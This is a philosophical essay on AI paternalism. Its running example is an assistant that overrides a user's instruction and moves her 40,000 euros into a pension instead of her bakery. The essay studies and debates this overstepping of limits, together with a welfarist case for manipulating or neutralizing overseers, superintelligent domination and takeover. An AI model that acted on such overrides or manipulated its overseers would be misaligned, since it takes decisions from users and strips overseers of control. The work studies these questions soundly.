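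In a Tanner lecture, Richard Kraut denies that goods such as knowledge and accomplishment are valuable apart from experience. He would rather say that intellectual exploration and a sense of accomplishment make a life go well, because these are experiences. If he is right, Lena lost the experience of being a baker, and her welfare score already includes that loss. But an assistant could show its users two buttons, let them press whichever they prefer, and then carry out its own top-ranked option regardless. As long as nobody found out, users would have the full experience of choosing. Nozick wrote in 1989 that people want to choose actually and freely, not merely to appear to. Anyone who thinks the dummy buttons deprive users of something has to agree with him.

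It is less clear how much the original thought experiment proves. In *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010), Felipe De Brigard reversed it by asking students to imagine that they had been in a machine all along, by mistake, and could stay or return to their real lives. Of those told nothing about their real lives, 46 percent chose to stay. So did 87 percent of those told they were really in a maximum-security prison, and half of those told they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco. If people cared mainly about contact with reality, we would expect far more of them to leave. De Brigard suggested that people who refuse to plug in may be attached to the life they already know. Hindriks and Douven (2018), in *Nozick's Experience Machine*, found that 29 percent of participants would plug in but 53 percent would take a pill offering similar experiences, so some of the reluctance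 may be about the machine's tank and electrodes.

But attachment to the status quo does not explain Lena's complaint, because she wanted to leave the life she knew and the assistant kept her in it. The surveys also do not test participation directly, because in every version the respondent decides whether to be in the machine. A better test would be to ask people how they would feel if somebody else had plugged them in for their own good.

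### Being part author of a life

In *The Morality of Freedom*, Raz says that an autonomous person is part author of her own life and shapes it through successive decisions. She is only part author because she doesn't choose her parents, her talents or market prices. He thought autonomy required the mental abilities to form and carry out plans, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation.

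Joseph Raz used two cases to illustrate that people who make choices all day still don't have autonomous lives if they lack adequate options. In the first, a man who has fallen into a pit has enough food to survive, but can decide only such things as when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. In the second, a woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that constantly hunts her, so she can think only of escape.

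Lena kept her mental abilities and many of her options, but she lost independence in one important decision because the assistant replaced her plan for the money with one it had ranked higher. One override does not end her autonomy, but a pattern of them could. If the assistant obeyed her about groceries and movie tickets but overruled her about work, savings and where to live, she would still make thousands of choices a year, but her situation would begin to resemble that of the man in the pit. A provider could truthfully report that its assistant follows 99.9 percent of users' instructions even if it treated them this way.

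### Scanlon's three reasons for valuing choice

In *The Significance of Choice* (1988), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon asked why someone might want what happens to her to depend on how she responds to alternatives. The first kind of reason is instrumental. A diner usually wants to order for herself because she is likely to pick something she will enjoy. This reason depends on the circumstances, since someone who knows nothing about a cuisine may eat better if a friend orders. Assuming the assistant really did know better, Lena lost nothing of instrumental value.

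Scanlon's second reason is that a choice can represent the person who makes it. He wants to choose his wife's anniversary present himself, even though she would choose something she liked better, because the present then reflects his feelings and his knowledge of her. Similarly, the bakery would have represented what Lena cares about. The pension represents a ranking she rejected, even if she later enjoys the income.

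The third reason is symbolic. In *Responsibility and the Value of Choice* (2013), Scanlon describes teenagers whose mothers insist on choosing their clothes. The teenagers may feel humiliated because other people their age choose for themselves. Adults normally decide what to do with their savings, so an override can suggest that Lena lacks ordinary competence. This reason overlaps with the objection from disrespect, but the representative reason does not. Even if nobody learned of the override and it implied nothing about her competence, the pension would still not express her choice.

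Choosing can also be bad for the chooser. Scanlon mentions Sophie, whom a guard forces to decide which of her two children will live. She would have been better off if the guard had chosen, because the result could not then have meant that she loved one child more. So the value of taking part varies with the decision.

Scanlon uses these reasons to explain when laws that restrict people's choices for their own good are likely to seem justified. The choice must be likely to cause very serious loss, the circumstances must make people unreliable at avoiding it, and little representative value must be at stake. The tendency to choose badly must also be so common that the law does not mark out any group as inferior. He thinks he loses almost nothing by having a seat-belt buzzer in his car. The override of Lena meets these conditions much less well. A life at 60 instead of 75 is hardly a catastrophe,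 the bakery meant a great deal to her, and the assistant restricted one customer rather than everybody.

### What people give up to keep a decision

If people cared only about results, they would not accept worse results to decide for themselves. Bartling, Fehr and Herz tested this in two stages in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (2014). Participants first played a game in which they could choose a project and an effort level, or leave both to a partner. Each participant stated the lowest effort by the partner at which she would hand over the decision. At that effort level, she should have been indifferent between keeping control and giving it up. Each option amounted to a lottery with known odds and prizes.

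The participants later put a cash value on the same lotteries, with no decision to keep or hand over. On average, they valued the lottery from giving up control about 17 percent more than the lottery from keeping it, so in the game they had accepted less attractive lotteries to stay in charge.

Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) found a similar pattern in *The Control Premium*. Participants could bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly, and they separately reported how likely they thought each was to succeed. Given those beliefs, maximizing expected earnings would have meant betting on themselves in 56.4 percent of decisions. Participants actually bet on themselves in 64.9 percent, and the average participant gave up 8 to 15 percent of expected earnings to keep control. The calculation uses participants' own estimates of their chances, so overconfidence alone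 does not explain the difference.

A doctoral thesis from Hamburg, *On the economic value of decision rights* (2023), found that participants who placed more intrinsic value on deciding tended to have a stronger preference for self-determination and, when they stood to lose money, for keeping other people from interfering. Aversion to paternalism was not a significant motive. If the same is true outside the laboratory, resentment at being patronized is not the only reason people like Lena want to take part.

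Even a small part in a decision can affect whether people accept a machine's judgment. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people to forecast students' test scores and let them decide whether to use an imperfect statistical model. Participants were considerably more likely to use the model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by only two percentile points. However, participants may have just wanted to correct the model's mistakes, and forecasting a stranger's test score is very different from deciding how to live.

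These experiments measure how much people will pay for control, but none of them establishes a right to decide. Someone willing to give up 15 percent of her expected earnings to choose her own investment should still let an adviser choose if he can raise those earnings by 25 percent. A welfarist can therefore accept all the data and treat participation as one more item in Lena's score.

### From a loss to a wrong

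People often lose valuable things without anyone wronging them. Someone who narrowly misses out on a job may lose more than Lena did, including years of meaningful work, but has no complaint if the employer chose fairly. To show that the assistant wronged Lena, a critic has to show that she had a claim to take part in the decision, not just that she would have benefited from taking part.

The best argument for such a claim draws on Scanlon's contractualism, the view that moral principles must be justifiable to each person they affect, on grounds that she could not reasonably reject. Applied to Lena, it runs as follows:

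1. An act wrongs a person if she could reasonably reject any principle that would permit it.
2. The override needs a principle such as "An assistant may set aside a competent user's decision about her own life whenever doing so would make her better off."
3. People have strong reasons to want important decisions about their lives to depend on their own choices, and some of those reasons do not concern results.
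4. An assistant can easily respect those choices, at little cost to anyone else.
5. So Lena could reasonably reject the principle, and the override wronged her.

Welfarists will object that a principle of deference also has a drawback, because it would have left Lena fifteen points worse off. But deference accommodates both users who want to decide for themselves and users who care most about results, since the latter can ask the assistant to decide for them. The override principle gives users who want to decide for themselves no way to do so whenever the assistant ranks another option higher.

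This reply does not help people who need protection but would never ask for it, and a welfarist will say that Lena is one of them. The contractualist has to answer that her reasons for wanting to shape her own life count even when acting on them lowers her welfare. The two disagree mainly about this claim, which the argument assumes without proving.

Scanlon also asks why people shouldn't trade choice for more security or efficiency if it is only one good among others. He offers three defenses of choice. First, the demand to let outcomes depend on people's choices is independent of the demand to promote their welfare, and the two can conflict. Second, people assessing social institutions would reasonably value certain choices particularly highly. Third, he suggests that choice seems special partly because it is the last thing needed to justify an outcome, once fair background conditions are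 in place.

Because the two demands are independent, the fifteen points do not automatically satisfy Lena's claim, but some benefits may still outweigh it. People value certain choices highly, which implies that the claim's strength depends on what the decision is about. Scanlon notes that moral arguments usually rely on a rough, standard estimate of how much a type of choice matters, since nobody knows its exact value to each person. By that standard, deciding how to earn a living matters a great deal, while choosing between two nearly identical savings accounts matters very little. An assistant that moved Lena's money to the account with higher interest might therefore exceed its instructions without depriving her of a significant part in directing her life.

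### Decisions people gladly hand over

A defender of the override can point out that people readily let others decide for them. They ask doctors to choose between antibiotics, leave taxes to a spouse and put their savings in funds they never examine. If everyone were entitled to take part in decisions about their own life, all those helpers could seem to be doing something wrong.

In *Value of choice*, Walker (2020) avoids that conclusion by distinguishing the opportunity to choose from the act of choosing. He discusses a patient who does not know which treatment to have and tells his adult daughter to decide. If what matters is that others treat the patient as a competent equal, nobody has wronged him, because he had the opportunity to choose and preferred not to use it. The case is harder for theories that value choosing as a way for people to make their lives their own. Walker thinks these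 theories suggest that doctors should insist that competent patients choose for themselves, even when they would rather not.

So Lena's claim is more plausible as a claim to the opportunity to decide. She can let the assistant pick her pension fund without losing anything it owed her, just as a diner can ask a friend to order for her. But if the friend secretly cancels an order the diner placed herself, the friend is making a choice she didn't ask them to make.

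Walker adds that people have a genuine opportunity to choose only if others act on their answer. A hospital does not give patients that opportunity if it asks them to choose but honors only the choices it approves of. The assistant did something similar when it listened to Lena and then paid into the pension anyway. But Walker is mainly concerned with patients who refuse beneficial treatment, and he does not think doctors must provide whatever treatment a patient requests. The pension payment, which Lena had refused, is therefore more clearly wrong on his account than an open refusal to pay for the bakery would be.

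This reading of the claim creates a problem for followers of Mill. A person who willingly hands over every important decision for ten years may lose much of what Mill valued without anyone having wronged her. AI systems that steer people while always letting them decline could make this situation common.

### Whether an opt-out is enough

Cass Sunstein, a law professor at Harvard, calls such systems "choice engines". In *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024), he argues that they could save people money and time, and protect their health, by correcting for missing information and for biases that lead people to harm their future selves. A choice engine might estimate how much fuel a car buyer will use and recommend a car on that basis, while leaving her free to buy another. In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity, partly because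 they can adapt to what each person cares about. He also warns that self-interested designers could use them to manipulate people, and calls for legal safeguards.

*Paternalism after behavioral economics* (2026) distinguishes coercive paternalists, who favor mandates and bans, from libertarian paternalists, who favor nudges such as warnings and automatic enrollment because these leave people free to choose. Overriding Lena's decision was coercive in this sense. A libertarian paternalist might have notified her that the 40,000 euros would go into her pension on Friday unless she opened the app and confirmed that she wanted the money to go to the bakery.

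Suppose Lena never saw the notice. Koralus (2025) points out in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* that people may stay with a default because they never consider the choice it contains, and that they recover that choice only by spending time on it. In Scanlon's example of when this is acceptable, a gym that is closing warns members that it will give away anything still in their lockers after April 1. A member who forgets his old shoes has no complaint, because he had a choice even though he never decided to give them up. But Scanlon thinks that when the stakes are high, anything less than an explicit, conscious decision may not protect people well enough. One unread notice may therefore be adequate for a pair of shoes, but not for 40,000 euros that Lena had already told the assistant to spend on a bakery.

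A better opt-out would be easy to notice and use, and would take effect before the money moved. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, a critique of *Liberal AI*, argues that even this would not preserve what matters most. It quotes Sunstein's remark that the words of *On Liberty* "are epistemic, but the music is romantic", and objects that he then considers only the epistemic argument. A buyer who accepts an engine's recommendation may get a better car, but she has not weighed the tradeoffs or questioned her priorities. If she does this with every major decision for a decade, she will still be free to opt out but may no longer have the judgment to do it well.

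Another objection in the critique concerns who decides what counts as a mistake. A choice engine is meant to recommend what a person would choose if she were informed and unbiased, so it has to classify some of her choices as mistakes. It might treat Lena's willingness to risk her savings as a bias when it is one of her values. After she has accepted enough recommendations, her preferences may come to match the engine's model of her, which will look like evidence that the model was right from the start.

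These are predictions, and the evidence for them is indirect. Cosmos Institute cites a 2025 study by Bastani and colleagues in which high-school students with access to ChatGPT scored 48 percent higher on practice math problems but 17 percent lower on a later exam without it. A version that gave teacher-designed hints instead of answers largely avoided the decline, which suggests that the harm depends on how a system helps. Math exercises may also be a poor guide to decisions about one's life. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* (Mitelut, Smith and Vamplew, 2023) reports simulations of simple learning agents that received recommendations from truthful, non-coercive AI systems. The agents' choices could still narrow, and their goals could change drastically even when the AI's influence on their values was far weaker than other influences. The simulations show that an opt-out need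 not prevent these changes, but they don't show that the changes happen to people.

Sunstein's defenders can reply that refusing help also has drawbacks. Koralus, who shares many of the critics' concerns, thinks modern life is becoming so complex that people without AI assistance may be unable to pursue their aims effectively. *On Liberty* itself calls it absurd to live as if earlier generations had learned nothing, and argues only that people should interpret past experience for themselves. If an engine chose Lena's insurance and phone contract, she might have more time to think about the bakery.

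Another common defense is that nudges are inevitable, because every form has some default and every menu has some order. Koralus answers that not every arrangement of options is an attempt to steer people, just as a city can acquire its layout without anyone planning it. An employer can also require staff to say yes or no to a retirement plan rather than enrolling them automatically. Koralus adds that presentation barely changes many choices, and cites a 2022 analysis that found no evidence that nudging works after correcting for publication bias. If ordinary nudges are that weak, they take little away from people but also do them little good. Choice engines would take more away and do more good if personalization made them stronger.

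Whether an opt-out preserves participation therefore depends on what the user was owed. If she was owed practice in choosing, an opt-out she never uses does not preserve it. A good opt-out can provide an opportunity to choose, if that is what she was owed, and she may accept the loss of practice. But Scanlon holds that people may demand choice "under reasonably favorable conditions", and a user's ability to judge is among those conditions. If a provider's engine gradually destroyed that ability, offering an opt-out would not excuse the provider.

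## Testing for one party's exclusive control over the outcome

If the assistant had ranked the bakery first, it would have paid the 40,000 euros as Lena asked. It would not have displaced her judgment, but it would have obeyed her only because its ranking happened to agree with hers. With a different ranking, it would have put her money into the pension despite the same instruction. If Lena has a complaint about this, it is that the assistant has the power to decide either way, and that complaint applies even in years when the assistant does everything she asks.

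### Power that depends on one party's will

Republican philosophers, whose name comes from ancient Rome and not from any modern party, call this kind of subjection domination. The Romans contrasted the free person with the slave, who depended on a master's will however much the master let him do. In *Domination and Subordination*, Philip Pettit (2026) gives the example of an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out about the government but lets the worker say what he likes at election time. The worker then speaks without interference, but only with the employer's permission.

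Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, quotes the definition that Pettit published in 1997. It has three conditions, and one party dominates another to the extent that it meets them:

1. It is able to interfere with the other party.
2. Its power to do so is arbitrary.
3. The power extends to "certain choices" that are open to the other party.

Pettit counts more than force as interference, including removing an option, replacing it with a different one, misrepresenting it, and credibly threatening to do any of these. Lena's assistant could remove the bakery by spending the money elsewhere, make it a worse option by delaying the payment for a long time, or misrepresent it by showing her only bakeries that failed.

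A power is arbitrary in this sense when its use depends only on the holder's judgment and nothing forces the holder to track other people's interests as those people understand them. Pettit now stresses that the word is descriptive and means roughly "unchecked", so someone could hold an arbitrary power and use it wisely for a lifetime. An assistant that chose well for Lena every time would still have arbitrary power over her. A spending limit that she set and can lift interferes with her but does not dominate her, because she controls it.

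The third condition refers to "certain choices" because some choices matter more than others. Pettit thinks domination is clearly objectionable when it affects the basic liberties, which are the choices a person needs to flourish in her society. His examples include managing one's own affairs, having access to material resources and making contracts. An assistant threatens these liberties if it can redirect Lena's savings against her wishes, but hardly does so if it can only rearrange her playlist. Pettit requires only enough security for people to look one another in the eye without good reason for fear or deference, and social norms can sometimes provide that where the law does not.

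On this account, a person can be dominated without knowing it. If Lena found out that her assistant had always been able to overrule her, she would learn that she had been less free than she thought. But the dominating party must know about its power, because Pettit holds that people who do not know they have the means to interfere are not strictly able to interfere. So if the capacity to overrule users had emerged in training and nobody at the company had noticed, the company would not have dominated Lena until it discovered the capacity, though it might still have been negligent.

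In a passage that Sparrow quotes, Pettit suggests that a decision stops being arbitrary if the people it affects can more or less effectively contest it when it does not answer to their interests or ideas. A complaints form that produces only an apology would not meet that standard. An appeals panel is a harder case. A citizen who appeals against her tax bill may lose without being dominated, since taxes need a common rule and she shares control of the institutions that make it. Lena's decision to open a bakery needs no common rule and is hers alone, so she can contest an override effectively only if she has the power to refuse it. A panel that could uphold the override because the pension was better for her would just be another party with power over her decision.

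### A friendly superintelligence as a master

Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, applies this theory to superintelligence, a system that far exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually every domain. In 1970 Marvin Minsky, a founder of artificial intelligence, remarked that if people were lucky, computers might decide to keep them as pets. Researchers who worry about such a future have mostly asked how to make the system friendly, so that it keeps caring about human welfare. Sparrow argues that this would not be enough, because people would still be pets even if the system treated them kindly.

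Luck (2024), in *Freedom, AI and God*, sets the argument out in steps, roughly as follows:

1. People should want to be free.
2. If so, they should not want anything to dominate them.
3. Anything with the capacity to interfere arbitrarily in their choices dominates them.
4. A friendly superintelligence would have that capacity.
5. So people should not want a friendly superintelligence to exist.

Sparrow considers several versions of the objection that the system's friendliness counts against the fourth step. One is that the system would interfere only when doing so served our interests. He replies that a benevolent dictator is still a dictator, because freedom has to be resilient enough not to disappear as soon as a stronger party decides it should. Power that follows people's interests is compatible with their freedom only if they could resist it.

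A friendly system might instead ask people what they wanted and then carry it out, like a civil service. Sparrow sees some merit in this, since AI can clearly be a tool for reaching our own goals. But he says that power must be "hostage to reason". A government must give citizens reasons they accept and lose its power if they remain unconvinced, in the last resort because they can overthrow it. Writers on superintelligence commonly assume that such a system could defeat any attempt to limit it. If they are right, people could not take away its power even if it consulted all of them.

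The hardest case for Sparrow is a system built so that it never wants to harm people, which he admits pushes republican intuitions to their limits. He answers that if the system could harm people should it ever want to, they still depend on its will. They would be free only if its design made it impossible for it to want to harm them. Sparrow doubts that anyone could impose such a limit on a superintelligence, and he is unsure whether a system so limited would count as an agent. He also warns that a system with fixed motives might hold on to an idea of people's interests that they no longer shared.

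The doubt about agency helps his case less than it may appear to. If the limits held and the system was therefore not an agent, it would not dominate anyone, just as a dam does not dominate the town below it. Researchers on friendly AI might welcome that result, but the republican worry would then apply to whoever had chosen the limits and could still change them.

Sparrow concludes that if superintelligence is a real prospect, concern for freedom gives people strong reason to halt research that might produce it. He allows that there might be circumstances in which they should agree to become its pets. Lena's assistant has nothing like a superintelligence's power, since she can cancel it. But his reply about benevolence applies to her provider. If Lena complains that the company can overrule her, the company's good intentions don't answer her complaint.

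### The comparison with God

Morgan Luck, a philosopher at Charles Sturt University, asks whether this argument proves too much. He applies it to God as Richard Swinburne conceives of him, a being who is omnipotent, omniscient and perfectly free. Swinburne infers that such a being would also be perfectly good, because it would know which action was best and nothing irrational could divert it. With God in place of the superintelligence, the argument implies that people should not want God to exist.

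Luck finds that each of Sparrow's replies also applies to God. God's goodness does not answer the objection, because the machine's benevolence did not answer it. People could neither overthrow God nor look God in the eye as an equal. God cannot want to do wrong, yet theists do not usually infer that God is not an agent. Most people also cannot want to torture a child for fun, and they are still agents. So anyone who would be glad to learn that God exists has to reject one of the premises.

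Luck rejects the first. He thinks people should want optimal freedom, meaning as much freedom as they can have while a properly motivated power can still step in when it is right to do so. He describes two futures in which humanity, corrupted by luxury, decides to attack alien civilizations before they can become rivals. In one, a superintelligence that cannot act against human interests lets the attack go ahead, and humans destroy or dominate all other sentient life. In the other, the superintelligence stops the attack. Luck thinks this second future is plainly better, even though the system dominates humanity.

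Republicans can resist by accepting the conclusion about God, as some atheists would. But Luck's futures do show that domination is not always the worst option. They help Lena's provider much less, because the superintelligence intervenes to protect the aliens. Stopping people from harming others is not paternalism, and a power limited to that purpose would not have extended to Lena's savings.

Luck's other example does concern the good of the person subject to the power. He cites Anca Gheaus's argument that parents should be able to dominate their children, though only as far as good child-rearing requires. But he notes that children are vulnerable in ways that adults are not, and that benevolent domination may be permissible for children but not for adults. He is also not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to hold such power. A company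 with quarterly targets resembles Swinburne's God even less than a superintelligence would.

### Whether an improbable override makes anyone less free

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer defend the older view that people make someone unfree by preventing her from acting. They reply to republicans that the power to prevent matters only to the extent that someone is likely to use it. If a master is extremely unlikely to interfere with someone, his power barely reduces that person's freedom.

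Suppose Lena gives her assistant 5,000 instructions a year, and the chance that it overrules any given one is one in a million. The chance of an override in a year is then about 0.5 percent, so she could expect to wait about 200 years for the first. Carter and Kramer would say she is almost exactly as free as a customer whose assistant could not overrule her.

Republicans often answer that people who live under another's power flatter and appease, even when nobody interferes. Carter and Kramer can explain this without the idea of domination. A slave who must flatter his master is prevented from combining frank speech with going unpunished. Likewise, if Lena has to split a large payment into small ones to keep it below the assistant's threshold, she cannot both ask plainly and get what she asks for. A theory of prevention can count the loss of that combination too.

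A better republican answer is that the company controls the probability and could raise it from one in a million to one in ten with a single update. Carter and Kramer can include the chance of such an update in their estimate, so the two sides disagree only when that chance is also tiny. Suppose two customers each face the same one-in-a-million risk. The first has software that cannot move money without her approval, and the risk is that a bug defeats the safeguard. The second has software that could overrule her whenever the company liked, and the risk is that the company's managers, who strongly believe in obeying customers, change their minds. Carter and Kramer have to say that these customers are equally free, while Pettit would say that only the second depends on someone's permission.

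Laborde (2024), in *Being Free, Feeling Free*, shows that republicans cannot ignore probability either. She describes republican unfreedom as subjection to a risk of arbitrary interference, and considers members of racial and sexual minorities who live in fear of rogue police officers or harassers. She argues that in specific circumstances, whether someone counts as unfree can depend on which beliefs about that risk are warranted. This suggests that a provider's published record would matter for customers, since a customer with good grounds to expect an override is worse placed than one without them.

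Carter and Kramer also define interference more narrowly. Pettit notes that they count only prevention, which means removing an option. On that definition, an assistant that hid every successful bakery from Lena would not reduce her freedom, though they could object to the deception on other grounds. This makes their view less suited to judging software, which can influence people without removing any option. Their position is more defensible in the case of the two customers. The second customer's situation does seem worse in some way, but the difference may be in her standing in relation to the managers rather than in her freedom.

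### Standing as another person's inferior

Niko Kolodny, a philosopher at Berkeley, holds a view of that kind. In his 2023 book *The Pecking Order*, he argued that everyone has a claim against being set beneath another person in a social hierarchy. Kolodny (2025), in *Individualism, Systematic Domination, and Democratic Representation*, calls concerns about domination an "unstable amalgam" of two other concerns, one about being insulated from invasion and the other about hierarchy. On this account, Lena can object that somebody took control of her money and, separately, that somebody ranks above her.

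Kolodny holds that only natural individuals can be one another's inferiors or superiors, and according to Pettit he regards ranking a person below a collective body as a kind of category mistake. On this view, Lena cannot be inferior to a program or, strictly speaking, to a company. If she is anyone's inferior, she is inferior to the people who decide what the assistant may do, such as the executive who approved the override rule. This makes it harder for those people to blame the software. But it also implies that nobody would have a complaint of inferiority against a superintelligence that escaped all human control and ruled everyone equally. Sparrow's readers may take that as a reason to doubt the restriction to human beings.

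Hierarchy can exist without unequal power to interfere. Kolodny imagines a law that announces harsher and more condemnatory punishments for assaults on white people than on Black people, although both punishments deter equally well. Nobody gains any power, but the law still gives one group a lower status. A provider could do something similar by switching overrides off for wealthy clients and keeping them on for everyone else. Even if the assistant never overrode anyone, the company would be treating some adults as fit to run their own affairs and others as needing supervision.

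Pettit objects that subordination, as Kolodny describes it, requires the stronger party to exercise or welcome its power, or the weaker party to submit to it. A company could then presumably end the subordination by disavowing a power that it kept, and a customer could end it by refusing to defer. Domination, in Pettit's theory, would last until the power was gone. This makes his theory the better guide to a power that is secret and unused. When an assistant has already overruled someone, both theories support a complaint.

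### What one user can lose

Loss of control comes in several forms, and not all of them can happen to one person. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes three possibilities for what people would lose if AI systems acquired substantial power.

| Loss | What it consists of | Can one user suffer it alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | Another party has illegitimate power over her | Yes |
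| Incapacitation | She loses the capacity to build a flourishing life | Yes, though one override rarely goes that far |
| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over the shape of civilization | No |

The override left Lena with a home, a job and a larger pension, so it did not incapacitate her. It might have if the assistant had also controlled her housing, her job applications and her messages to friends. Disenfranchisement is a loss to the species, so it would be an exaggeration to say she suffered it because of one investment. Bales raises the possibility that many systems with modest goals could together cause such a loss without any of them aiming at it, but leaves that for separate work.

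He also separates power over people from power to do things. Gaining illegitimate power over someone always disempowers them, but when a researcher cures cancer, both the researcher and the patients become more capable. An assistant can therefore make its user more capable while dominating her. Lena can afford more at 63 than she could have with the bakery, but the company could do the same to her again.

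The answer then depends on what makes power illegitimate, which gives defenders of paternalism a possible reply. Bales discusses Amy Allen's example of an honorable basketball coach, who decides how the players train and who plays which position. He also cites a view on which power over someone is domination unless its holder exercises it for her benefit. On that view, only selfish assistants would dominate their users, so Lena's would not.

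Pettit rejects this view. In a 2012 passage that Luck quotes, he calls paternalistic interference "an exemplar of domination", because it follows the interferer's interpretation of your interests and discounts your own. The coach example supports Pettit more than it supports the paternalist, since Allen's players consent to the training. Few would call a coach's power legitimate if he locked unwilling people in a gym to improve their health, even though he would also be acting for their benefit.

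### Assistants that users can leave

Users can stop using current AI assistants, and the companies behind them can retrain them or switch them off, unlike Sparrow's superintelligence. Users' ability to leave weakens the complaint about control, while the companies' power mostly shifts that complaint from the assistant to the companies.

Steingrüber and Baum think that whether an assistant's built-in values coerce its users depends largely on whether those users can leave. If an assistant refuses to buy meat, its user can buy the meat herself or find another assistant. She is then no more coerced than a shopper whose local supermarket sells only vegan food. That would change if the assistant had become the standard way to shop and people could avoid it only with great difficulty. Steingrüber and Baum infer that a choice of differently aligned assistants could prevent coercion even if experts,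 rather than the public, decided each one's values.

This defense works better for refusals than for transfers. A user whose request is refused can go elsewhere before she has lost anything, but Lena finds out about the pension after the money has moved, and canceling her subscription will not reverse the transfer. The defense also requires alternatives that follow different rules, and ten assistants that run on one developer's model may all apply the same override rule.

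Leaving can also be difficult. In *Digital Domination*, Hamilton (2025) applies republican theory to targeted advertising and social media. He points out that avoiding Google's data collection would mean giving up email and document storage that many people need for work. Lena would face a similar difficulty, because a new assistant would start without three years of her records and would have to take over every payment the old one makes. Hamilton also notes that someone who leaves social media remains subject to politicians and laws that other people's feeds have influenced, but this has no close parallel in a decision about one customer's savings.

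Hamilton's examples also show how broadly the idea of domination can apply. A man shopping for an engagement ring uses a private browser window so that advertisements on shared devices will not spoil the surprise. Nobody has interfered with him, but he has arranged his behavior around a system he cannot control. Hamilton counts this as domination, while admitting that the stakes are low, and accepts that television and newspapers might qualify too. A complaint that applies so widely is informative only if it can be stronger or weaker, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports general agreement that domination comes in degrees. Lena's complaint is stronger than the shopper's because of what the assistant can do to her savings and how little warning she would get.

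Whether software can dominate anyone is also doubtful. Hamilton discusses an argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that automated government could reduce domination, because algorithms have no will of their own and leave officials less discretion. They add the important condition that a bank's customers must be able to challenge an algorithm's loan decisions, because an algorithm can transmit its creators' will. Steingrüber and Baum similarly conclude that if an assistant's values coerce its users, the people who set those values are the primary coercers and the assistant is their means, much as an abusive partner can coerce someone by restricting her bank account.

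Developers have used this control. In 2024 Victor Miller used ChatGPT to build a chatbot that would run for mayor, and OpenAI tried to stop the bid by blocking his access to the service. Hamilton grants that the decision may seem reasonable, but objects that a company was intervening in an election on its own authority. Developer control also protects users, because somebody has to be able to correct a faulty assistant. Republicans can accept such control and object only when no user, court or regulator can check it.

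A company might promise to be loyal instead. Lang (2025), in *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors*, defends advisers that take in information only from their own user. He thinks this design should rule out interference by third parties if companies honor it, and he treats getting companies to honor it as a separate problem. For a republican it is the main problem, because a user whose adviser stays loyal only because the company chooses still depends on the company's will. Lang does agree that preventing domination should come before making advice as good as possible, and he supports letting the public contest the norms that advisers follow.

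Lang was replying to Matthieu Queloz, who had also worried about an adviser's perfect memory. In a dispute about what someone really values, the adviser could tell her that she had felt differently on 132 earlier occasions, which she might find hard to resist. Lang answers that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that thirty close friends and relatives with the same evidence would be just as persuasive. That seems right about what she should believe, but thirty friends who agreed about Lena's deeper wishes would still not be entitled to move her money.

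### Why a welfare goal does not protect a veto

The provider could try to make the power safe by giving the assistant an accurate goal of promoting its users' welfare. As described earlier, Clark argues that a system with such a settled goal would have no reason to preserve people's ability to overrule it. Clark also estimates how little the goal would discourage the system from neutralizing the people who can overrule it.

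Suppose a system's goal is to maximize the total welfare of the people it serves, who all start at the same level. If a share ρ of them can overrule the system, and each of these overseers loses a share μ of her welfare when the system manipulates her, then manipulating all of them lowers total welfare by a fraction μρ. The goal still favors manipulation if it raises total welfare by more than that in other ways.

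Clark supposes that 20,000 people at AI laboratories and regulators oversee a system serving 8.1 billion, which makes ρ about 2.5 in a million. Even if manipulation destroyed all of the overseers' welfare (μ = 1), the total would fall by only 0.00025 percent. A gain of 0.1 percent would be about 400 times as large as that loss. In a community of 10,000 people with 200 overseers, ρ would be 2 percent and the goal would offer much more protection. The goal would offer no protection if the system counted only its customers' welfare and none of the overseers were customers.

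The estimate depends on the theory of welfare behind the goal. On a hedonist theory, the overseers lose nothing if they feel no worse. But on an account such as Martha Nussbaum's, control over one's environment is part of everyone's good, so losing honest oversight harms the whole population and the overseers' share of it no longer matters. A goal that treated autonomy as a limit rather than a quantity to add up would also rule out the manipulation. Clark concedes that the problem arises only for systems with very large effects. If the most a system can add to total welfare is smaller than the overseers' share of the population, the overseers' loss is enough to deter it. As in the off-switch game, a system that expects people to correct its mistakes has a reason to keep them able to do so.

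With a single user, the ratio is not a problem, because Lena is both the only person who can overrule the assistant and the only person whose welfare it counts. Her veto is still not safe, because an assistant with a perfectly accurate welfare goal would count the 7 points she loses when it takes the decision from her, find that she still gains 15, and overrule her.

It could also make her less likely to object. Clark distinguishes earned trust from capture. Lena might stop challenging the assistant because she has seen good results from it, or because it has hidden the bad ones. Either way, an outsider would see a customer who never objects, even if the system arranged her silence. So a provider cannot show that its users are in control by reporting how rarely they reverse the system's decisions. It would have to show that users see accurate results and that reversals work when they ask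 for them.

### One million disagreements

A friend who hides your keys controls one evening. If a single AI system overrules 1,000,000 users, each on a decision that was the user's to make, and is right 95 percent of the time, it leaves 50,000 of them worse off than if it had obeyed. All 1,000,000 can complain that it took control of their decision, including the 950,000 it helped.

| Share of disagreements in which the system is right | People worse off | People overruled |
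|---|---|---|
| 95% | 50,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 99.9% | 1,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 100% | 0 | 1,000,000 |

Greater accuracy can eliminate the harm without removing anyone from the last column. If the system has 10 million users and could overrule any of them, Pettit would also count the other 9 million, because he would see them as dependent on the company's will too.

Welfarists can use the same figures to defend the overrides. If the system was right in 95 percent of these disagreements, obeying the users would have let 950,000 people make themselves worse off. With the earlier figures of 15 points gained from a sound override and 50 lost from a mistaken one, the system gains 14.25 million points and loses 2.5 million, for a net gain of 11.75 million, or nearly 12 points per person. Anyone who objects to its control has to accept that obedience would have left these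 people worse off by that much on average.

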